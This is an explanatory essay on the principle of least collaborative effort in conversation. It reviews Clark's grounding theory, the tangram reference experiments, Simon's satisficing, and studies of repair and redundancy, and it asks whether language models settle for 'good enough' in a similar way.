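# Least collaborative effort in conversation, and whether language models settle for "good enough" in the same way

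## Conversation as joint action, and what satisficing means

The principle of least collaborative effort is the hypothesis that people in conversation try to minimise the work they do together, which can differ from the work each does alone. The Stanford psychologists Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) proposed it in *Referring as a collaborative process*, alongside an experiment in which pairs of students talked their way through arranging abstract figures. They also held that partners go on once they have understood each other well enough for what they are doing, without waiting for perfect understanding. That sounds much like satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's name for taking the first option that is good enough. The likeness raises the question of whether language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, settle for "good enough" as people do or say yes quickly for some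 other reason.

### Joint action and common ground

Alan points at a nearby sidewalk and asks Barbara, "Did you see my dog run by here?" Clark (1996) uses this example in *Using language* to show that asking a question takes two people. Barbara has to attend to Alan, make out his words, notice where he is pointing and work out what he means while he is still speaking. Alan knows this and chooses his words and gesture accordingly. Clark calls this a joint action, which two or more people carry out by coordinating their individual parts. A piano duet is another example. Heard on its own, one player's part may sound the same as it did in solo practice, but in the duet every decision about when to start or slow down depends on the other player. Clark was arguing against an older view of language in which one person encodes a message, another decodes it, and a scientist can study either of them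 alone.

Alan's question also depends on things he and Barbara already share. They both speak English and can see the sidewalk, and Barbara must be able to connect "my dog" with a particular dog. This is their common ground: what partners know or believe and take each other to know or believe. Some of it comes from belonging to the same communities, such as English speakers or dentists, and some from shared experiences, including the conversation so far.

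The second half of that definition concerns what partners take each other to know. Suppose Ken and Maggy agree one morning to meet at the British Museum at noon. Clark (2025) explains in *Common Ground* that each must expect the meeting, believe that they both expect it, and believe that they both believe they share this expectation. This can be written as an endless list: both have the information, both have the information that both have it, and so on. Nobody could check such a list. Even its first four lines contain 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 separate propositions for two people, and over 11,000 for a group of ten.

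The philosopher David Lewis replaced this endless list with three conditions involving a shared basis, here the spoken agreement. Ken and Maggy both know that they made the agreement, it indicates to each that they both know this, and it indicates to each that they both expect to meet. A basis can be strong or weak evidence, so common ground can be more or less secure, and partners have to decide how secure it needs to be.

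### Four levels, and two kinds of acceptance

Clark (1996), in *Meaning and understanding*, divides what Alan and Barbara do into levels, each pairing something the speaker does with something the listener does. He calls these levels together a ladder of joint actions.

| Level | Speaker | Listener | In the dog example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | produces a signal | attends to it | Barbara listens and looks where Alan points |
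| 2 | presents words | identifies them | she makes out "my dog" |
| 3 | means something | understands it | she grasps that he wants to know whether she saw the dog |
| 4 | proposes a joint project | takes it up | she tells him |

Each level needs the ones below it. In *Grounding*, Clark (1996) discusses a recorded exchange in which Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the last words. Nina is unsure what she heard and asks, "Have a car?" She answers no only after Roger confirms it. Her query is a repair at level two, and the answer at level four has to wait for it. The lower levels can also be completed without the highest. A court stenographer has to hear and identify a witness's words, and usually tries to follow them, but nobody expects the stenographer to answer the witness.

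The most important distinction here is between levels three and four. At level three, a listener can accept that she has understood the speaker. She can do this with a nod, a "yeah" or, according to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, just by letting the conversation move on. At level four, she can agree to what the speaker proposes, which commits her to an action or a position. In *Joint projects*, Clark (1996) discusses a university interview in which Arthur asks Beth what modern poets she has been reading. Beth says she likes Robert Graves, but Clark points out that she could have understood the question and still refused to answer it.

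Clark's 2006 chapter *Social Actions, Social Commitments* describes two people, Ann and Burton, putting together a wooden TV stand. Ann holds out a screw and asks whether Burton wants to stick the screws in. Burton agrees by taking the screw. He could instead have said, "No, you do it," which would have shown that he understood her completely but refused. In Clark's account, someone who fully understands a proposal can accept, alter, reject or disregard it.

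The two kinds of acceptance often sound the same. When Burton suggests that they do the top piece next, Ann says "Okay", which commits her to a plan (a joint commitment, in Clark's terms). Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs quote a different transcript of assembly instructions, in which a speaker says to take the spout, adds that it is the little one that looks like the end of an oil can, and hears "Okay" before saying where it should go. From that "Okay", the speaker learns at least that the listener knows which part is the spout. A count of quick okays would not distinguish between the two kinds of acceptance. People also sometimes agree heartily to a plan they have misheard, so a yes at level four can rest on a failure at level three.

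### Simon's satisficing

Simon described satisficing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), a year before he named it. He was criticizing the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows the available options, can put a value on every outcome, and picks the best option. In the probabilistic version, each option *a* leads to an outcome *s* with probability P(*s* given *a*), each outcome has a value V(*s*), and the chooser takes the option with the largest sum of P × V over all its outcomes. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could do, this calculation in any complex choice.

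The replacement requires much less computation. V takes only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory, and the boundary between them is called the aspiration level. The chooser looks for an option whose possible outcomes all score 1. If options come up one at a time, the chooser takes the first that passes and stops looking. Simon's example is someone selling a house who regards anything over $15,000 as satisfactory. If offers of $16,000 and $25,000 arrived together, the seller would presumably take the larger, but a seller who has to answer the $16,000 offer before hearing the other accepts it. Simon also tried a procedure of this kind on two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but the search for a clearly good move needed to examine fewer than 100.

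The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a seller who gets no acceptable offers will eventually lower the price. Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in 1956, arguing that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimise.

Maximising can look like satisficing from outside, a complication that appears in Simon's own appendix. A seller who knew how likely each future offer was could work out the best acceptance price for each day, which equals what the seller can expect to get by turning down that day's offers and waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, any amount between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and the house must be sold within three days. On the last day the seller takes whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day anything above $15,000 is worth taking.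 Half the second-day offers are above $15,000, with an average of $17,500, and the other half of the time the seller waits for the last day's offer, worth $15,000 on average. Waiting past the first day is therefore worth $16,250 on average, and that is the right acceptance price for the first day. Like a satisficer, this seller sets a threshold and accepts the first offer above it. But the maximiser calculates the threshold from nearly complete knowledge of future offers, while the satisficer starts high and adjusts it as offers come in.

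### Is Clark's criterion a form of satisficing?

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs wrote that partners try to establish understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, named this the grounding criterion and observed that understanding can never be perfect. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, had used the phrase "well enough for current purposes", which Clark still used in a 2025 encyclopedia entry. Simon's word "satisficing" appears neither in that entry nor in the opening chapter of *Using language*. Clark did draw on Simon's work in the 2006 chapter, but for the idea of breaking a problem into smaller ones. Satisficing is therefore an interpretation of Clark's criterion that others have to defend.

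This interpretation is reasonable as far as understanding goes. In both theories someone works until a standard is met and then stops, and the standard can shift. But Simon's seller compares a series of offers with a private threshold, whereas Clark's partners are usually working on one utterance and have to satisfy themselves together that it has been understood. Moving from level three, understanding, to level four, taking up a proposal, is a bigger step. Clark's criterion concerns whether a meaning is clear enough. The claim that people also take the first proposal that is good enough is separate, partly an extension of Clark's theory, and needs its own evidence.

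Neither Clark nor Simon provides a test for satisficing in conversation, but four observable marks drawn from their work can serve as one. The first is that acceptance depends on quality, so that people reject a poor proposal or a muddled description. The second is that it depends on the stakes. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs expect a listener to want more certainty about directions to a house she must find than about small talk at a party. The third is that it depends on the effort of continuing, so that people accept sooner when another round would take more work. The fourth is that it depends on the partner's effort as well as one's own. Simon's seller, who decides alone, could show the first three marks but not the fourth, which is the one that would make the effort collaborative.

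A quick yes does not by itself show any of them, because politeness can also produce one. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that a listener who rejects a speaker's description risks offending the speaker, and may also reveal her own incompetence if the description should have been adequate. They add that wanting to avoid extra steps also discourages her from rejecting it, and may even lead her to feign understanding. Social caution and effort-saving therefore predict the same behaviour in an ordinary conversation, and are hard to separate by observation alone.

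Quick acceptance can also have explanations unrelated to manners. Someone might simply favour whatever comes first. Reordering the options would then change the choice, but it could also change a satisficer's choice, because a satisficer who meets two good options in turn takes the first. A better test is to put a bad option first, which a satisficer would pass over and someone with a pure preference for the first would accept. Someone might also be unable to compare the options, and accept because nothing looks better than anything else. Asking them which option is better would test this. If their judgement is no better than chance, a quick acceptance is weak evidence of a standard. Finally, the first proposal may be the best one, in which case a careful maximiser would have taken it too.

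### What effort could mean for a language model

A language-model dialogue partner is a program built around a neural network that developers have trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to respond usefully to people. It takes in the conversation so far and produces a reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word. When a person gives a longer description, it tends to take more time, more attention and more breath. For a model, the different measures of effort don't always rise together. The length of the visible reply is the easiest to count, but a two-word answer can follow thousands of tokens of working that the user never sees. Computation is closer to physical effort, though a company or its customer pays for it, and there is no good reason to assume that a model tires or is relieved to stop. Any tendency to be brief may come from training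 or from an instruction in the prompt. The user also spends effort reading, and text that took very little computation to generate can take a long time to read. A finding that a model "saves effort" therefore means little unless we know whether it reduced the visible text, the computation or the user's reading time.

Common ground is also different with a chatbot. Clark argued in 2025 that people treat chatbots as nonstandard agents and play along with the pretence that they are real ones. Chatbots have no childhood or home town and don't belong to communities such as nuclear physicists, so a physicist may wonder how much can go unsaid. Developers can store notes from earlier conversations to give a model at least a record of a shared past. But if Clark is right about the pretence, people may set a different standard for a chatbot than for a friend, so conversations between people and models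 would not reliably show how people behave with other people, or models with other models.

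## How two people settle on a reference

Around 1970, most accounts of reference treated it as the speaker's job alone. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) describes the psychologist David Olson's version, in which a speaker surveys the things she could be talking about and picks a description just sufficient to single one out. To pick out a small circle beside a large circle and a small square, she says "the small circle", because "the circle" and "the small figure" each fit two of the shapes. Clark and Bangerter think this account is wrong to assume that she does this alone and in one step, and that it makes no difference who is listening or what the two of them have said before.

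Part of their evidence comes from an experiment in which a student on the Stanford campus handed people a photograph of four types of flower and asked them to describe the colour of "this flower". When one flower stood out slightly, 55% of people described it straight away, compared with 15% when none did. The rest asked which one he meant. On Olson's account nobody should have been able to answer without asking, since the phrase fits all four. But a listener can often make up for an inadequate description by working out what the speaker would expect her to notice, and if that fails she can ask. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs treated this question and whatever follows it as part of the act of referring.

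### The acceptance cycle

For their 1986 experiment, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs adapted a task that the psychologist Robert Krauss and colleagues had devised in the 1960s. Two students sat with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same 12 tangram figures, black silhouettes made by rearranging the seven pieces of an old Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the figures in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had them in a random order. The director had to get the matcher to put her figures in the target order quickly and accurately, and the two could talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then told them about any mistakes, shuffled both sets and had them repeat the task, for six trials in all.

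The figures have no ordinary names. In a pilot with pictures of six common animals, many directors could simply say "the zebra" or "the bear" from the start. With the tangrams, each pair had to find a description that worked for both of them, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe how they did it as a cycle:

1. One partner presents a noun phrase, *x*.
2. The other accepts it, rejects it or postpones the decision.
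3. If she doesn't accept it, either partner refashions it. They can repair it (giving *x′*), expand it (*x* + *y*) or replace it with something else (*z*).
4. The partners judge the new version in the same way, and carry on until they both accept one.

In one exchange, the director's description, *x*, was of a person who seemed to be carrying something that stuck out to the left and looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher answered, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" She was implicitly rejecting *x* and offering a replacement, *z*, which the director then had to judge. He laughed and said that was it, and the matcher completed the cycle by saying "Okay". They had settled on her description, and the director used it himself on the next trial.

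An expansion keeps the original description and adds to it. Another director described a man reading, with his book held to the left, and the matcher replied, "Okay, kind of standing up?" Her "okay" accepted the description so far but put off a final decision until he confirmed the extra detail. When he said "Yeah", she said "Okay" again, this time to mean that she had finished.

When the matcher said a final "okay," she asserted that she had identified the figure and put it in the right place, and she took for granted that she accepted the director's way of describing it. Directors sometimes couldn't tell how much of this she meant, so they checked by asking something like "You've got that one, right?" The task also makes it hard to separate accepting that something has been understood from agreeing to a proposal, because a matcher who has understood which figure comes fourth has no reason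 to refuse to put it fourth. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about how people agree to proposals, though it is informative about the first kind of acceptance.

### Opening phrases

Speakers can start the cycle with phrases they know to be inadequate, which would make little sense if they were trying to identify the object in one step. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs distinguish six types of opening phrase by how the speaker delivers them and what the speaker expects to happen next. The percentages are shares of all opening references on the second and sixth trials. Most of the rest were new descriptions, such as saying that a figure is dancing.

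| Type | Example | Expected next move | Trial 2 | Trial 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary: one smooth phrase | "the guy leaning against the tree" | partner lets the conversation go on | 52% | 72% |
| Episodic: one phrase in two or more bursts | "the goofy guy that's falling over, with his leg kicked up" | partner lets the conversation go on | 11% | 5% |
| Installment: a pause for approval after each part | "the one with the triangle to the right", then, after an "okay", "With the square connected to it" | partner explicitly accepts each part | 0% | 1% |
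| Provisional: a phrase the speaker at once finds inadequate | "the one that doesn't look like anything", then "It's kind of like the tree?" | speaker expands it | 17% | 6% |
| Dummy: a stand-in | "the whatchamacallit" | speaker expands it | 0% | 0% |
| Proxy: the partner supplies the phrase | the director stalls at "number 12 is, uh", and the matcher says "Chair" | first speaker explicitly accepts it | 0% | 1% |

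A speaker can also end most of these with a rising tone, called a try marker, to ask the listener to say whether they have understood before the speaker goes on. In this experiment the tone was poor evidence that directors were unsure, because they also used it to show they were partway through a list.

The evidence for the six types is uneven. Elementary phrases became more common as the pairs agreed on descriptions, and episodic and provisional ones became rarer, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs expected. But the transcripts contained no dummy phrases, only five clear proxies, and hardly any installments, so the case for those three types depends on examples from other conversations. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also say that their rules about which move should come next need more support.

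### From 41 words to eight

On the first trial, one director said that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating", except with two arms sticking out in front. On the second he called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?" and on the third "the person ice skating, with two arms". On the fourth and fifth he said that the next or fourth one was "the ice skater", and on the sixth he said only "The ice skater." His whole utterance shrank from 20 words to three. By changing *a person* to *the person*, he also treated the description as something the matcher already shared. No director assumed this on the first trial, when they all began by describing what a figure looked like or what its parts were.

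This director was unusual in needing only one turn for the figure each time. On average, directors took 3.7 turns per figure on the first trial and about one on the sixth, while their words per figure fell from 41 to 8. The fall was steepest between the first two trials. Most of the extra work disappeared, and the norm became what Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call a basic exchange, in which the director presents a phrase and the matcher accepts it without refashioning it, usually with "okay".

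| Share of figure placements with | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a basic exchange | 18% | 55% | 84% |
| a matcher's request for expansion | 36% | 12% | 3% |
| a matcher's request to confirm an added detail | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| a replacement by the matcher | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| a follow-up after acceptance | 35% | 12% | 5% |

The directors also corrected themselves less, with 85 self-repairs on the first trial and six on the last. The pairs made few mistakes despite this brevity, as only 2% of the 576 placements were wrong.

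Olson's account could explain some of the shortening. Within a trial, each figure placed leaves fewer candidates for the next description. Picking one figure out of 12 takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With six figures left it takes about 2.6 bits, and the last figure takes none. Directors did use fewer words as they went down the list, and sometimes didn't mention the last figure.

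Descriptions got shorter as fewer figures remained, but this effect was smaller on later trials. Each step down the list shortened the description by an average of 4.6 words on the first trial, 1.0 on the second and only 0.4 on the sixth. A purely informational account would predict the same rate on every trial, because the candidates run out at the same rate each time. The shrinking effect is what one would expect if the partners were relying on earlier agreements. Once they both know which figure is "the ice skater", the phrase works as well with 12 figures on the table as with two.

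A defender of the informational account might point out that a short phrase has less room to shrink, but this doesn't seem to fully explain why position had less effect by the sixth trial. If the effect had shrunk in proportion to the overall word count, which fell from 41 to 8, each step on the sixth trial would still have saved about 0.9 words. The actual saving was less than half of that. The comparison is rough, because phrases like "number four is" stay the same length whatever follows them.

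The list-position result shows that the history of the conversation matters, but not that the matcher's part in it does, because a director who had privately settled on 12 names would also stop taking into account how many figures were left. *Concurrent Feedback, Confirmation, and the Encoding of Referents in Verbal Communication* (Krauss and Weinheimer, 1966) provides better evidence of the matcher's role. People who spoke into a tape recorder shortened their repeated references less than people with a partner who could answer, so practice can't explain all of the shortening.

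The 1986 experiment was also small. Its 576 placements came from eight conversations between Stanford undergraduates fulfilling a course requirement, and the same student was the director throughout each session. The experimenters told the students to be accurate and reported errors after every trial. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs therefore assume that both partners set a high standard for understanding, and they acknowledge that their findings don't directly test the idea that people stop once they understand well enough for current purposes. People might accept a much lower standard in casual conversation.

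### Conceptual pacts

Different pairs came to see the same figure differently. One director described the ice skater as a ballerina, and another described it as a person with a leg sticking out at the back. Most directors began with a resemblance like these and then added geometric details, such as a diamond at the top, to help the matcher find the right card. By the sixth trial, directors had mostly dropped the geometry, and 77% of definite references relied on the resemblance alone. One pair never agreed about a figure, but the name the director ended up using, "your monk and my machine-gun", was still good enough to identify it.

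Susan Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, called such an agreement a conceptual pact, a temporary arrangement between particular partners about how to view and name a thing. To show that pacts affect word choice, they needed a case in which the agreed name was not the most economical one. They used sets of pictures of everyday objects. "Shoe" was enough when a set contained only one shoe, but when it contained several, the director needed a more specific name, such as "loafer". When the experimenters then returned to a set with only one shoe, the director should have gone back to "shoe" on Olson's account, but directors often kept the more specific name, especially if they had used it many times.

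In another of their experiments, directors going back to the simpler set were less likely to keep the specific name if they had changed partners. Both groups had the same practice with the word and the same objects in front of them, which suggests that the difference came from what they had agreed with a particular person. The experiment also shows that pacts don't always produce the shortest description. A familiar name may contain more information than the partner needs, but changing it could make her wonder whether the director means something else.

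Speakers might instead repeat a word simply because they have just heard or used it. In *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue*, Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod (2004) argued that much of what looks like consideration for a partner comes from this sort of automatic alignment. Brennan and Clark's partner effect is hard to explain by repetition alone, but people do carry descriptions from one partner to the next. In a maze game that Garrod and Gwyneth Doherty (1994) describe in *Conversation, Co-ordination and Convention*, players who kept changing partners within a group took their ways of describing positions with them, until most of the group used the same kind of description. Pairs who stayed together differed more from other pairs. People with a new partner are therefore less bound by an old agreement, but they still draw on it.

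The partner also matters before there is any pact. Ellen Isaacs and Clark (1987), in *References in Conversation Between Experts and Novices*, had pairs arrange pictures of New York landmarks. Pairs finished fastest when both partners knew the city. Directors who knew it used fewer proper names with a matcher who didn't. A name like "the Chrysler Building" saves effort only if the matcher knows which building it is. These directors seemed to judge a partner's knowledge from the first few landmarks and apply that judgement to later ones.

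### Listening in

If two people share the work of agreeing on a description, someone who hears every word without taking part should be at a disadvantage. Michael Schober and Clark (1989) tested this in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*. A director told a matcher how to arrange 12 figures while an overhearer listened and tried to arrange the same figures. All three were strangers who started with the same background information. The matchers were more accurate than the overhearers, and overhearers who listened from the beginning did better than those who started at the third trial.

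Late overhearers were at a disadvantage because they missed the first two trials and never heard why a figure was called "the ice skater". Early overhearers heard every trial but were still less accurate than the matchers. Schober and Clark's explanation is that partners settle on whatever description works for the two of them. A director might try "ballerina" and then "ice skater", and stop once the matcher recognises the figure and says "okay". An overhearer who needed a third description wouldn't get one and couldn't ask for it.

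In experiments of this kind, people who weren't part of the original conversation still identify the figures far more often than chance. Clark and Schaefer found in *Concealing One's Meaning from Overhearers* (1987) that even partners who try to hide their meaning from a listener often fail. The descriptions that pairs settle on are abbreviated, but an outsider can often work out which figure "the ice skater" refers to, for example, because the figure does look something like one.

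*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), a paper on the limits of using supervised learning to model how partners establish understanding, draws on Clark's distinction between side-participants and overhearers. Side-participants belong to the conversation even when nobody is addressing them, while overhearers have no rights or responsibilities in it. Overhearers can be bystanders, whom the speakers know about, or eavesdroppers, who listen secretly or at a later time. By that definition, a language model trained on transcripts of other people's conversations is in the position of an eavesdropper, with access to the descriptions that partners reached but no part in reaching them.

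Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) used the distinction to study what speakers assume about people who have been listening. Directors described the tangrams to one partner several times and then switched to another. They kept using their short references if the new partner had been a side-participant, but if the new partner had been a bystander, their references became longer and less definite again, even though they knew the bystander had been listening. The saving in effort therefore depends partly on whether the speaker counts the new partner as a party to the agreement, as well as on what that partner has heard.

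Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark also list experiments that confirmed the collaborative account's predictions for partners who had different goals, had different expertise or were trying to conceal their references. These experiments make the basic findings more secure than eight pairs could, although they all came from Clark or people who have published with him.

### An early computer model

The cycle is explicit enough to program. Heeman and Hirst (1995), in *Collaborating on Referring Expressions*, wrote it as a short loop. One partner presents an expression, and the partners judge it. Until the judgement is "accept", they refashion the expression and judge it again. Either partner can judge or refashion, so neither controls the conversation.

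In their model a referring expression is a plan. Its smallest parts are actions such as signalling an intention to refer, attributing a property to the object ("is a bird") or relating it to something else ("is in" another object). Both partners must believe the object has each property, and the speaker adds properties until only one candidate is left. The hearer tries to reconstruct the plan from the speaker's words. If he can't satisfy the conditions of a step, for instance because nothing he can see fits the description, he treats that step as the error. The partners can then repair that step and keep the rest, much as the matcher did when she asked whether the man with the book was standing up.

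Heeman and Hirst made acceptance easier by requiring each partner to accept the other's judgement that an expression is problematic, and to accept any new version the other proposes as the current plan. If the new version still fails to identify the object, the partners repeat the cycle. The program also exchanges symbols that stand for utterances instead of English sentences, and both partners already know how reference and collaboration work. The cycle ends when the partners accept an expression, however many attempts that takes. Because it doesn't measure effort, two programs could follow it perfectly without trying to save each other any work.

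## What collaborative effort is and whether people minimise it

Clark and Brennan define collaborative effort as all the work both partners do on a contribution, from the moment one of them starts it until both have accepted it. According to the principle of least collaborative effort, people try to keep this total low, however much of it falls to the speaker. She can leave something out if her partner can easily fill it in, but should take more trouble if he would struggle.

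In older theories of least effort, such as Olson's, the speaker only had to find the shortest sufficient phrase. Clark and Brennan treat the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims as a version of the same idea. Grice asked speakers to be brief and to give as much information as the exchange requires, but no more. These theories accounted for the listener's need to understand the phrase easily, but not for the work of fixing a bad first attempt.

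Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs draw different predictions from the two views:

| | Least effort | Least collaborative effort |
|---|---|---|
| First phrase | the shortest that singles out the object | can be one the speaker knows is inadequate |
| Work put into the first phrase | enough to make repair unnecessary | less, if repair is cheap |
| The speaker makes a mistake | no prediction, because the first attempt succeeds | the speaker corrects it before the partner has to ask |
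| The listener doesn't understand | no prediction, for the same reason | the listener says what the problem is, where possible |

Recorded conversations contain behaviour that the older view can't explain. Speakers use stand-ins such as "the whatchamacallit", and they correct themselves before anyone can ask, as when one said "this year I mean this quarter". When someone said they were staying until Monday, the listener asked if that meant a week from tomorrow, rather than just "What?", and the first speaker answered "Yah".

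Speakers could avoid most of these repairs by working harder on the first attempt. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give three reasons why they don't. The first is time pressure. When one speaker stalled at "That tree has, uh, uh", a partner supplied "tentworms", which was quicker than making them both wait. The second is complexity, because a long description can be hard to take in all at once. A man explaining how to assemble a pump mentioned "the small blue cap we talked about before?" and waited for a "Yeah" before saying where to put it. The third is ignorance. If a speaker doesn't know what her partner will recognise, more careful planning won't help, but she can try a phrase and see what happens. Clark and Brennan's later list replaces complexity with errors, since speakers could prevent many slips by taking longer over each sentence but don't.

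A poor first attempt can take fewer words overall than a careful one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a four-word phrase works 70% of the time, the partners need another 11 words to sort things out when it fails, and the listener always finishes with a one-word "okay". The exchange then takes an average of 4 + 0.3 × 11 + 1 = 8.3 words. A 14-word phrase that always works takes 15 words with the "okay". The short phrase would have to fail more than 90% of the time before the long one took fewer words on average.

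Now suppose the partners are writing to each other by slow mail, and sorting out a misunderstanding takes as much effort as writing 40 words. The short phrase now takes an average of 4 + 0.3 × 40 + 1 = 17 words of effort, while the long phrase still takes 15. The phrases and the chance of a misunderstanding haven't changed, but a careful first attempt is now worthwhile because repair takes more effort.

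### The costs of different media

Clark and Brennan (1991) list 11 costs that change with the medium:

| Cost | Who pays | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | speaker | an unfamiliar object is harder to describe than a familiar one |
| Production | speaker | speaking is faster than typing, and typing is faster than handwriting |
| Reception | listener | watching someone type and backspace letter by letter is tedious |
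| Understanding | listener | an email's reader has to remember what it is replying to |
| Start-up | both | a caller has to find a number, but someone in the same room can just speak |
| Delay | both | a pause that would seem odd in speech goes unnoticed in a letter |
| Asynchrony | both | a well-timed "okay" is easy in speech and hard on a keyboard |
| Speaker change | both | taking turns is easy face to face and slow by letter |
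| Display | both | people in the same room can point at things |
| Fault | both | mistakes look worse in an email, because the writer had time to revise it |
| Repair | both | a misunderstanding by letter takes more letters to clear up |

They predict that people will use whichever of the available techniques takes the least effort from the two partners together. In conversation, a long pause can suggest that the speaker has dropped out or is hinting at something, so people start talking before they have a perfect sentence and fix it as they go. A letter writer can take as long as she likes over a sentence but can't rely on the reader to ask a quick question, so she has more reason to get it right before posting the letter.

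People do adapt in roughly this way. Clark and Brennan report that people use more words when talking than when typing, and that faster typists use more words than slower ones. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe an experiment by Philip Cohen in which one person told another how to assemble a water pump, either by telephone or by typing messages that appeared on both screens. Instructors on the telephone were more likely to ask their partners to identify a part before going on, a check that takes longer on a keyboard.

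The list's weakness is that its items have no common unit. One can explain long emails as a way to avoid the effort of repairs, and short ones as a way to avoid the effort of typing. The principle makes a firm prediction only once someone has decided how much each item matters, and Clark and Brennan don't do this.

### When saying more saves effort

Ray, a caller to a personal finance radio show, asked whether his mother's income from a certificate of deposit meant that he couldn't claim her as a dependent. Harry, the host, said that it did. Ray said "It does", and Harry replied, "Yup, that knocks her out." The last two remarks add no information, so if speakers wanted only to use as few words as possible, they would leave them out.

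The computer scientist Marilyn Walker (1992), in *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, argued that remarks like these are evidence of what the listener has taken in. By repeating Harry's words, Ray showed that he had been listening and had heard them correctly. A paraphrase is stronger evidence because it also shows how the listener interpreted them. Listeners can repeat or paraphrase a statement without agreeing with it. Another caller, Ruth, checked that Harry wanted her to put the full 15 thousand dollars into a two-and-a-half-year certificate, and then objected, "Gee. Not at my age."

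In a later study of the same show, about 12% of utterances repeated something that people had already said or implied. Walker (1995), in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue*, used simulations to find out when this sort of talk pays for itself. She scored each conversation with a formula:

performance = quality of solution − collaborative effort

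Walker defines collaborative effort as the total number of messages, inferences and memory retrievals by both partners, each multiplied by a weight that the experimenter sets. Clark and Brennan leave these weights open. Walker also adds up effort over the whole conversation, so a misunderstanding that surfaces ten turns later still counts, whereas Clark and Brennan stop counting effort on a contribution once both partners have accepted it.

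In her simulations, two programs furnished a two-room house together. Each had 12 pieces of furniture worth between 10 and 56 points, and they had to agree on four pieces for each room. When one program proposed an item, the other either accepted it by moving on to the next proposal or rejected it and suggested something better. Both started with every item's value stored in memory, but they could use only the facts they managed to retrieve.

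Walker varied how much of their memory the programs could search, how much each kind of work cost, what the task demanded, and whether the programs made redundant remarks. She ran 200 conversations for every combination of strategy and memory level that she compared. The main results were:

| Task | Redundant remark | Effect compared with leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Each valid item earns its points | the value of the proposed item | no reliable difference when all processing was free; helped programs with medium memory when retrieval was the main cost; hurt those with low or high memory when a message cost 10 points |
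| The programs must also share the same reasons for each choice | the value of the proposed item | helped at every memory level when processing was free; at 10 points a message, still helped with low or medium memory but hurt with high |
| Only pairs of matching colours in different rooms earn points | a reminder of an item already in the plan | helped at every memory level, even at 10 points a message |
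| One invalid step ruins the whole plan | a note that an item is no longer available | helped with medium or high memory; no reliable difference with low |

Redundant talk therefore helped mainly when the partners had to reach the same conclusions or when mistakes were heavily penalised. Under the settings that made retrieval the main penalty, each message deducted one point and each retrieval deducted 0.01, so a reminder had to save more than 100 retrievals to be worth sending if it changed nothing else. Reminders could also do harm. On the first task, programs with little memory did worse when one of them kept announcing that an item was no longer available, because these announcements made more useful facts inaccessible.

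A program that could find only one option might agree to it without retrieving its value, on the assumption that any furniture was better than none. This would not be satisficing, though it would look like it from outside, because the program would not have compared the proposal with any standard.

The simulations show that the shortest conversation doesn't always take the pair the least effort. They can't show that people try to minimise their joint effort, because Walker assumed that the partners were a team and gave each program a fixed way of talking. Her formula also differs from satisficing, because it rewards further work on a plan that is already good enough, provided the improvement is worth more than the effort.

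### Repair in 12 languages

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, tested the principle in everyday conversation rather than in an experimental task. They recorded families and friends talking in 12 languages from five continents, including Lao, Siwu from Ghana, and Argentine Sign Language. In about 48 hours of conversation they found 2,053 cases in which someone signalled a problem with what another person had just said, about one every 1.4 minutes.

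All 12 languages had the same three basic ways of doing this. A listener can make an open request such as "Huh?", ask about a particular part with a question such as "Who?", or offer an interpretation for the speaker to confirm, such as "She had a boy?" More specific requests take more work from the listener. Open requests averaged 3.7 characters, questions about a part 10.4, and offered interpretations 13.0. The more specific the request, the shorter the speaker's reply relative to the original remark, because a "Huh?" usually calls for a full repetition and an offered interpretation may need only a "yeah".

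Dingemanse and colleagues found that listeners asking for clarification tended to choose the most specific question they could, even though saying "Huh?" every time would have taken them less effort. When nothing in particular was interfering with the conversation, they estimated a 39% chance that a listener would choose an open request such as "Huh?". This rose to 78% if there had been noise during the original remark and 76% if the listener had been busy with something else. In both cases, she might have caught too little to ask anything more precise. If an open request didn't solve the problem, the chance that the next attempt would also be open was only about 17%.

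They also found that a repair was, on average, about as long as the remark it fixed, even though a repair involves two turns. When they matched repairs with randomly chosen remarks instead, the repairs were about 1.7 times as long. The pattern held in every language they studied, so the principle is unlikely to describe only English speakers or Stanford students.

It is less clear that specific questions save effort overall. The ratio of the repair's length to the original remark's didn't differ across the three kinds of question, from "Huh?" to "She had a boy?". That might be because people use them in different circumstances. Measuring the saving would require knowing what would have happened if a listener who could have asked "Who?" had said "Huh?" instead. For a 40-character remark, an average open request and a full repetition come to about 44 characters. An average question about one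 part would save effort if the answer was shorter than about 33 characters, which seems likely when the listener only missed a name.

Dingemanse and colleagues see some altruism in these choices, but a listener also has selfish reasons to be specific. She gets the missing piece sooner, doesn't have to hear the rest again, and shows that she was paying attention. The recordings are therefore good evidence that listeners take on work they could have left to the speaker, but weaker evidence of their motives.

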